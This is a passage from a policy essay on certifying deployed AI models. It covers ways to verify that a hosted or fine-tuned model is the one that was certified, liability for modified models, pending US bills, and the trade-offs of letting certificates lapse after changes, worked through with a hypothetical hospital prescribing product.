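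Anyone can check one of these proofs in about a hundredth of a second, but producing one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The hospital's model is more than 100 times larger. The first version also does not cover separate filter models, which a safety certification would usually need to cover.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Most AI services give customers none of these checks. Abraham and Bucknall, who proposed the three-part trigger discussed earlier, used their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure what companies offer. They scored nine companies that provide their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI.

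The scorecard has 29 main questions, such as whether customers can keep using an exact version and whether safety reports name the version tested. One person answered them using public documents and ordinary customer access. A second researcher checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how closely two raters would agree. A low score shows only that outsiders cannot confirm a company's practices, even if the company may keep excellent internal records. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026, and some companies may have changed their practices since.

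| What outsiders can find or do | Providers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of how to fix an exact version | 5 |
| Test and publish results under the terms of service | 3 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, partly |
| Confirm that the system in use is the one evaluated | 0 |

A model name that includes a version can still be ambiguous. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results. A name can also stay the same while the model changes, as when DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

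Anthropic is the provider that received partial credit. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released version, and customers can request that version by name. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. As with every provider in the study, customers must rely on the company's assurance that they are getting the version they requested.

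A model can also differ between hosting services. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the number format in which it runs each model's weights. A certificate would therefore need to name the hosting service as well as the model.

One host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and request the identical version months later. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as evidence that companies could tie evaluations to fixed versions if they chose to. With the hash, customers can know which version a test result describes, but they still have to trust Replicate to load that version.

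Outsiders who run their own tests may break the terms of service. Cohere, among the highest scorers for disclosure, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking too. They counted all six companies as restricting outside tests, which is a strict reading of the other five companies' terms. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. A certification scheme could also refuse to certify a service whose terms prohibit testing.

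### Comparing a service with a reference model

An outsider who can see only a service's answers can compare them with those of a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes two such tests. One collects answers from both and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance. The other collects one answer per prompt from the service and usually 100 per prompt from the trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answer is typical of the trusted copy's answers.

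These tests have to allow for honest differences. Two hosts can run identical weights with different randomness settings, penalties for repetition or default system prompts, and all of these affect the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tries to ignore such differences. It runs the trusted model over each answer from the service and measures how surprising the model finds the words, compared with what it would expect of its own writing:

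*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Legitimate settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together, so the test first chooses the randomness setting that brings the scores as close as possible to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, because a service that secretly sends some requests to another model should produce a few of them. The alarm threshold, set by running the trusted model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, was between 5 and 8 such answers out of 200.

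Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 apparently honest services that hosted two open-weight models. The false alarm rate was below 1% for 23 of them and at most 6.9% for the rest. They then simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a different model. With 200 requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Running it cost less than $0.16 in fees and took up to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The two older tests detected none of these substitutions when the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same differences in honest services.

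The test did worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model. In one case it almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the older release. A lightly fine-tuned copy might be equally hard to detect, though the study did not include one. The test also raised an alarm in 79% to 99% of audits of a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Those alarms would be false if taken as evidence of a swapped model, but a certification body might want to know about the prompt anyway.

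False alarms add up when tests are repeated. If a certification body tested a service every week and the false alarm rate was 6.9%, an unchanged service would trigger three or four alarms a year. An alarm should therefore be investigated before anyone declares that the certification has lapsed.

All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, so the developer of a closed model has to share its weights with the tester. They also assume that the provider treats the tester like any other user. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider cannot recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

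### Comparing a service with its own past

Someone without access to the weights can still test whether a service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues' method uses prompts for which two or more words are equally likely to begin the model's answer. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie. To find such prompts, the tester sets randomness to its minimum, sends many very short prompts three times each, and keeps those whose answers differ between tries.

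The tester then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference and sends it three more times at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, which would look like a broken tie. The method therefore averages the results of five prompts. The chance that all five produce this false signal at once is about 1 in 1,000.

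Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on small open-weight models that they had altered. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.9 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, and 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best competing method that also used only the model's answers scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

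The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Public records directly confirmed one of these, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. There were no similar records for the other seven, so the false alarm rate in real use is uncertain.

In a separate survey of 131 services, the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78%. Some services hide the model's reasoning, so the tester never sees the first word the model produces. Like a hash, the method can also reveal a change without indicating whether the change matters. An update to the server's hardware could break a tie just as fine-tuning does.

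### What outsiders still cannot see

Suppose the software company hosts the hospital product itself, so hospitals see only the product's answers. The table shows how likely each method would be to reveal each of five unannounced changes.

| Change | Hardware attestation | Comparison with certified weights | Comparison with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new notes | Yes | If the answers differ enough | Probably |
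| A more compact number format for the weights | Yes | Often not, because the test tolerates it | Probably |
| A reworded system prompt | If the report covers the prompt | If the answers differ enough | Probably |
| Removal of a filter | If the report covers the filter | Only with prompts the filter would block | Unlikely |
| A different model for 1 request in 1,000 | If the report covers the routing software | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

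Filters are hard to check from outside because they do nothing most of the time. A tester could ask thousands of ordinary medical questions without discovering that the company had switched off its weapons filter. To find out, the tester would have to send dangerous requests, and the provider might suspend the account for sending them.

Routing, the choice of which model or server handles a request, is also hard to observe. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that discloses it in its replies. If the company sends 1 request in 1,000 to a cheaper model, a test of 200 random requests has an 18% chance of reaching that model at least once. And if the company routes by customer, a tester with an ordinary account might never reach the model the hospitals use.

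Private copies of open-weight models are even harder to check, since outsiders cannot send them prompts. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes that trusted hardware in a user's device regularly check randomly chosen layers of the model for a hidden watermark. This works only on devices with such hardware and cooperating software, so someone who has trained away a model's refusals can avoid the check by running the model on another computer.

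A hospital that installs the product on its own servers can check the model by hashing the files and comparing the hashes with the certificate. But nobody outside the hospital, including the original developer, can do this without the hospital's cooperation, which limits any duty the developer could have to monitor what others do with its model.

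## Who answers for a modified model, and what a lapse would do

When a certification lapses, buyers can no longer rely on its findings, but someone still has to test the modified product, repair it and perhaps pay for any harm it does. The company that modified the model could be responsible, or the original developer, or both. The law could also leave responsibility undecided until someone is hurt. Williams and colleagues compare these options and suggest that a combination may work best.

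### The company that made the change

The FCC holds people responsible for a radio they have modified without authority from the holder of its certification, and an AI rule could treat downstream developers the same way. Williams and colleagues list possible duties, such as registering with an authority, updating the original documentation, testing the modified model, replacing damaged safeguards and reporting incidents. If the original developer has written a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use), the modifier could show that its version still fits that argument instead of starting from nothing.

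A regulator could then act against a company that had made a model dangerous, without waiting for the original developer to intervene. Even if companies only had to register the models they modify, regulators would know how many modified models there are and who makes them, which they can now only estimate.

However, the regulator would have thousands of companies to supervise. Some small firms would leave the market because of the cost, and others would ignore the rule because they did not expect anyone to check. Williams and colleagues also expect a shortage of expertise. If all these companies had to produce safety cases, there might not be enough people who could write good ones, or enough officials to read them closely.

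Some modifiers also couldn't comply with the rule, because a company that fine-tunes a hosted model may be unable to repair the refusals it has weakened. Requiring such companies to test is reasonable only if the provider is required to help them.

### The original developer

US lawmakers have so far preferred to regulate original developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on model developers alone. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered computing providers and auditors, but it never became law.

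These duties could extend to what other people do with a model. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for attempts to remove safeguards, and cut off customers who try. EU rules already impose similar duties on sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives, who must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions.

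Another suggestion is to cap fine-tuning, for example at 10% of the computation used in the original training. For the hospital's model, 10% would be 6.3 × 10²³ operations, or 150,000 times what the software company used to fine-tune it on clinical notes. Like the EU's one-third rule, the cap would therefore not affect fine-tuning on that scale.

If only the original developer has duties, a regulator may have no power over a downstream developer that makes a model dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that a company could also exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid it to do itself. A cautious developer might prohibit nearly all modification, or store its customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them.

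Shared responsibility avoids some of these problems if each company answers for what it controls. Williams and colleagues compare this to US food additives, whose makers must include directions for safe use so that food producers stay within the approved limits. An AI developer could publish the conditions under which its test results hold, and a downstream developer that went outside them would answer for the result. But a limit on the number of fine-tuning tokens is a poor guide to a model's safety, unlike a limit on an additive's concentration. The developer could probably be most confident that its results hold for the exact weights, filter and tools it tested, but almost every downstream developer would breach those conditions.

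### Nobody until someone is harmed

Lawmakers could add no new duties and leave the matter to tort law, under which people who carelessly injure others must compensate them. This costs companies little if nothing goes wrong. In some cases tort law may work better when applied to downstream developers than to original ones, because the risks of a specialised product are easier to foresee. For example, a company that builds prescribing software can foresee that a wrong dose could injure someone.

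Proving who was at fault is much harder. Suppose a patient receives ten times the right dose. The error might come from the original weights, the fine-tuning, a scaffold that dropped part of the record, or the doctor who signed the prescription. The patient can see none of the evidence except perhaps the signature. Williams and colleagues mention one possible remedy, presuming that the developer was responsible unless it shows otherwise. A lapse rule could make that presumption easier to apply, since a court would know that the company had sold a version nobody had certified.

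Contracts can also shift the cost of any claim. The original developer's terms might require the software company to reimburse it, or promise to reimburse the software company. The company with more bargaining power will usually get the better terms, even if the other company could more easily prevent the harm.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who should pay for harm, including harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

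### A proposal to reach only some modifiers

Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for original developers will be necessary and that some downstream developers may eventually need duties too. They sketch three questions for selecting those downstream developers.

The first question is whether the original model is regulated. If not, the downstream developer has no obligations, because the aim is to protect existing rules, not to extend them to more models. If the model is regulated, the developer has obligations when it has knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or has another reason to believe its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of computation.

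A covered developer would have to register and explain what it changed and why. It would also have to show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that it had taken effective measures against the risk, such as adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs. Models that would pose no unacceptable risk even with their safeguards removed could be exempt.

This proposal would exempt most companies and is much better targeted than a computation threshold alone, but it depends heavily on what the downstream developer knows. The hospital software company did not intend to weaken its model's refusals. If it never tests them, it has not knowingly altered a safeguard and may have no other reason to suspect a problem. A competitor that runs the test and finds a large drop in refusals would be covered immediately. The proposal would therefore give companies a reason not to test, unless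 it also required a short safety test after any fine-tuning of a regulated model.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that leaving this judgement to downstream developers is a limitation, and they say the scheme needs more research. In the meantime, they recommend voluntary guidance, and they want governments to add duties only after investigating whether modified models have caused recorded harms.

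### How three bills in Congress treat modified models

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed provisions on changes to a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which may differ from the July text on the points below.

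The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines "substantial modification" differently from the EU, as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a feature. The duty to reassess therefore arises when a developer lets other people change its model, even if no one does. This timing makes sense for open weights, because the developer loses control of them on release.

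The consequence is mild. The developer must publish a report on the modified model, including the results of any risk assessment made under its own safety framework, by the day it deploys the model. It does not need anyone's approval, so there is no approval to lapse.

The bill is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the original training counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up has trained a frontier model, however little computation it added, and would have to publish its own report or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It would not have to publish a report if only its own computation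 counts.

Even on the first reading, the start-up's report might contain little about risk. Only larger developers must have a safety framework, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the thresholds as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development. A company without a framework would have no framework assessments to report.

Under the arrangement closest to certification, the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's risk management was adequate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to follow its advice. The verifier would therefore also be accountable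 for its findings, which is rare in AI proposals and would be worth copying in a certification scheme.

An official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for which changes are substantial. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this office will be "unprepared" and "underpowered". If so, developers may have to decide for themselves which changes are substantial.

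The bill would not cover the hospital's model, which used 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold for a frontier model. Wrong doses are also not the kind of harm the bill addresses. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving help with weapons, certain unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, or a model that evades control. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

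The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the draft on 19 November. According to the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, and would introduce civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison of the bills.

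That last provision is probably the basis for the objection that the draft would make developers liable for later fine-tunes and so end open-weight release. The objection holds only if "their models" includes versions that other people have changed. Developers that released weights could then face claims over copies they cannot see or recall, and many would probably stop releasing them. If developers are liable only for what their own versions do, open-weight release could continue. Liability would also depend on whose intentions count, because a copy that a criminal has trained to attack computers does what the criminal intends but not what the original developer intended.

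The sponsors' announcement mentions neither fine-tuning nor open weights, so it neither confirms nor directly answers the objection. In it, Representative Don Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the legislative text from experts and safety leaders. Jacobs describes the emergency powers as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most fine-tuned models would not meet that description, but liability is a separate matter. An explicit clause on modified versions would settle the dispute.

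The MONITOR Act's effect on downstream developers depends on what counts as a release that needs approval. If every fine-tuned copy of an advanced model counts, thousands of developers would need approval, and a lapse would amount to a ban on distribution. If no fine-tuned copies count, a company could get a model approved and others could then remove the safeguards the approval was based on.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of the three bills that has not passed by then would have to start over in the next one.

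### The case for an automatic lapse

The main support for a rule that certificates lapse after any change comes from experiments on fine-tuning. In Behrouzi and colleagues' data, three models would have met a 30% limit on attack success before fine-tuning, but two of them exceeded it afterward. Certificates that still covered those two would have been wrong.

Many changes do no harm, and some fine-tuned models became safer. But if nobody has tested the modified version, a certificate for it is false even when the version would have passed. The harmless changes are a reason not to treat a lapse as a sign of danger. A lapse means only that the product is untested, and a scheme should word it so that buyers understand this.

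Automatic lapse is also clearer than a rule about substantial changes. EU providers were still waiting for guidance on that term in June 2026. A hospital can compare two hashes to see whether a model has changed, but it can't judge whether retraining was substantial. Automatic lapse still requires somebody to decide what belongs to the certified configuration, and the FCC has needed decades of exceptions to make its own rule workable. But a certification body can settle most of those questions once for each product, while a rule about substantial changes is likely to cause an argument over every update.

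The company that modifies the model bears the cost of proof, because it chose to make the change, profits from it and knows what data it used. When the FCC adopted its rule for modifiers, it observed that nobody has to modify a radio. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a hospital often has little use for a general-purpose model until someone adapts it, and Williams and colleagues describe this as work that original developers are unlikely to do. Even so, if the modifier does not pay for the test, the original developer or the hospital must, or patients bear the risk of an untested change.

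### The case against

A lapse doesn't oblige anyone to seek a new certificate, so the number of tests depends on how many versions companies want to sell to buyers who insist on certification. A student who fine-tunes a model for a class project has no use for a certificate. This is the reply to the most obvious objection, the number of modified models. If only 1% of the 900,000 models on Hugging Face needed a new certificate, that would mean 9,000 tests. The reply works only while certification is voluntary. If the law required a certificate for every model on the market, each lapse would ban the modified model until someone had paid for a test.

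Testing costs would burden small firms most, since a test costs about the same for a product with five customers as for one with five thousand. Certification bodies could charge small firms less, or accept a change control plan that covers several updates. Neither removes the advantage of a large developer, which can spread the cost of certifying its own medical version over far more sales. A strict rule might therefore leave hospitals with fewer suppliers. But weak testing also puts patients at risk, and a small supplier's mistake can injure a patient as badly as a large one's.

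Delay is a more serious problem because it can make the rule work against safety. A company that repairs a fault changes its product, so the repaired version loses its certification while the faulty one keeps it. The FCC had to issue waivers when its ban on changes threatened to block security updates. A scheme could instead include an exception that lets a company release an urgent repair at once and test it within, say, 30 days. Some companies would then describe ordinary updates as repairs, but the certification body could limit this by requiring evidence of the fault and a short test before release.

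Finally, a lapse has no effect on people who do not want a certificate. Losing certification would not matter to someone who trains away a model's refusals in order to get help with a crime, or to a company that runs an altered copy only for its own staff. Supporters of the rule can reply only that other certification rules would fail here too. Certification helps buyers choose between products, so a government that wants to stop private misuse needs other measures, such as criminal law or conditions on the original release.

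### Milder consequences

Williams and colleagues describe how drug companies in the EU and UK can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but need prior approval for changes that could affect its safety, quality or effectiveness. An AI scheme could be similarly graduated, with at least five possible consequences milder than ending all cover without warning.

| Consequence | What it would mean after fine-tuning | Main weakness |
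|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company tells the certification body and its customers what it changed | Customers may not know what to do with the information |
| Narrower certificate | Findings that the change could affect no longer apply, and the rest do | Someone has to know which findings those are |
| Targeted re-testing | The certificate continues if the new version passes selected tests | The tests may miss unexpected side effects |
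| Suspension | Cover stops for a limited time while the body investigates | Somebody has to notice the change and decide |
| Certificate for the unmodified model only | The fine-tuned version has no cover, as the certificate states from the start | Sellers may still trade on the original's certificate |

Giving notice takes so little effort that it could be required for almost every change. It also helps when the fault lies in the original model. EU food law requires businesses to know who supplied a product to them and whom they supplied, so that a contaminated ingredient can be traced in both directions. If a testing body withdrew an original model's certificate because of a hidden flaw, similar records would show which hospital products contained that model.

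A narrower certificate suits changes to the scaffold better than changes to the weights. When a company adds a prescribing tool, the findings about how the model answers questions in a plain chat window still hold there. After fine-tuning, it is hard to be sure that any behavioural finding still holds, because training on one subject can change a model's answers on others.

Targeted re-testing resembles the approval of generic drugs, whose manufacturers must show that their product is equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream developers could similarly show that a modified model meets the original's safety benchmarks. But regulators can rely on the original drug's trials because the generic has the same active ingredient. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so equal scores on a few benchmarks are weaker evidence that the modified model will behave like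 the original elsewhere.

Suspension is useful when the facts are unclear, for instance after an outside test of a hosted model suggests a problem. It is a decision about a particular product, so the company can have a chance to explain, and the certificate is restored if it was a false alarm.

A certificate that covers only the unmodified model has almost the same legal effect as an automatic lapse, because the fine-tuned version is uncertified in both cases. But buyers can read the limit on the certificate itself and don't have to know the scheme's rules on changes. However, the software company could truthfully advertise its product as "built on a certified model", and a busy purchasing department might take that as a certificate for the product. A scheme using this approach would have to restrict such phrases or require the seller to add that nobody has certified the modified version.

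### Open-weight models

Most of the duties that Williams and colleagues suggest for original developers are impractical for open-weight models, because the developer cannot control the copies. It can still take steps before release, such as testing harmful modifications, leaving a safety margin and publishing the limits of its tests.

The clearest arrangement is to certify only the exact file the developer published, identified by its hash, with modified versions explicitly excluded. A downstream developer that wanted a certificate would apply for its own. The original developer would answer for false statements about the file and for risks it should have tested for before release, but not for every later copy.

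This does little about deliberate misuse. In July 2026 a dispute broke out over whether the government should restrict open weights. Masnick writes in *ai safety*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models amid talk of countering Chinese AI. Nvidia organised an open letter defending the models. OpenAI and Google were not among the first to sign but did so within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. Anthropic said it did not want a ban, but Masnick argues that it wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

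Masnick firmly criticizes Anthropic's position, and both sides have money at stake. Anthropic had released no open-weight models and sells access to hosted ones, while Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models.

One contested condition is that open-weight models should resist modification. This would put the work on a well-funded company before it gives up control of the weights. It would also cover private copies, which a lapse can't affect. But a model that resisted every modification would be useless to the hospital software company, and developers don't know how to reliably protect refusals from modification.

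A requirement would therefore have to state which behaviour it protects and how much training that behaviour must survive. Requiring a model to keep refusing dangerous requests however anyone trains it would end open-weight release, because no known method achieves this. Requiring that a model not regain specified knowledge of biological threats after 300 million tokens of specialist training is closer to what O'Brien, Casper and colleagues achieved by filtering training data, though their models were a tenth the size of the hospital's. Such a narrow requirement could be reasonable for a few severe dangers. Meeting it would not show whether a hospital's fine-tuned model still checks for allergies.

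### The hospital's product under two rules

Suppose the software company has a certificate for its product and makes seven changes in a year: four quarterly retrainings of the model, one new tool and two urgent repairs to the filter. A full certification test takes eight weeks and costs $200,000, while a targeted test takes three days and costs $10,000. These figures are invented to show how the rules differ.

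An automatic lapse would require a full test for each change. Under the milder rule, the company would give notice of every change but would need a full test only for the new tool and targeted tests for the other six changes.

| | Automatic lapse | Notice and targeted re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests | 7 | 1 |
| Targeted tests | 0 | 6 |
| Total testing time | 56 weeks | 8 weeks and 18 days |
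| Total cost | $1.4 million | $260,000 |
| Cost per hospital, with 40 customers | $35,000 | $6,500 |
| Cost per hospital, with 5 customers | $280,000 | $52,000 |

If the tests must run one at a time, a year of changes would take more than a year to test under the first rule. Hospitals could keep using the last certified version, so their service would continue. The company would probably combine its updates and retrain less often, which would save money but leave the model trained on older data.

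It could not sensibly combine the filter repairs with other changes. If in March someone finds a prompt that gets round the model's refusals, a hospital that may use only certified software would have to run the vulnerable version until May. Under the milder rule, the hospital would wait three days.

In both cases the software company answers for its modified version, and the original developer answers for the file it released. If the company secretly retrains the model and keeps advertising the certificate, then under the first rule it has made a false statement to its customers. Under the second rule it has also failed to give notice, which a regulator could punish without showing that the retraining caused harm.

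The milder rule costs less because it skips most of the tests, but sometimes a skipped test would have found a problem. Suppose the June retraining leaves refusals unchanged but makes the model more likely to overlook an allergy mentioned early in a long record. A full test of the product would have a good chance of catching this, but a targeted test that covered only dangerous requests would probably miss it, and the hospitals would keep using the new version with a valid certificate.
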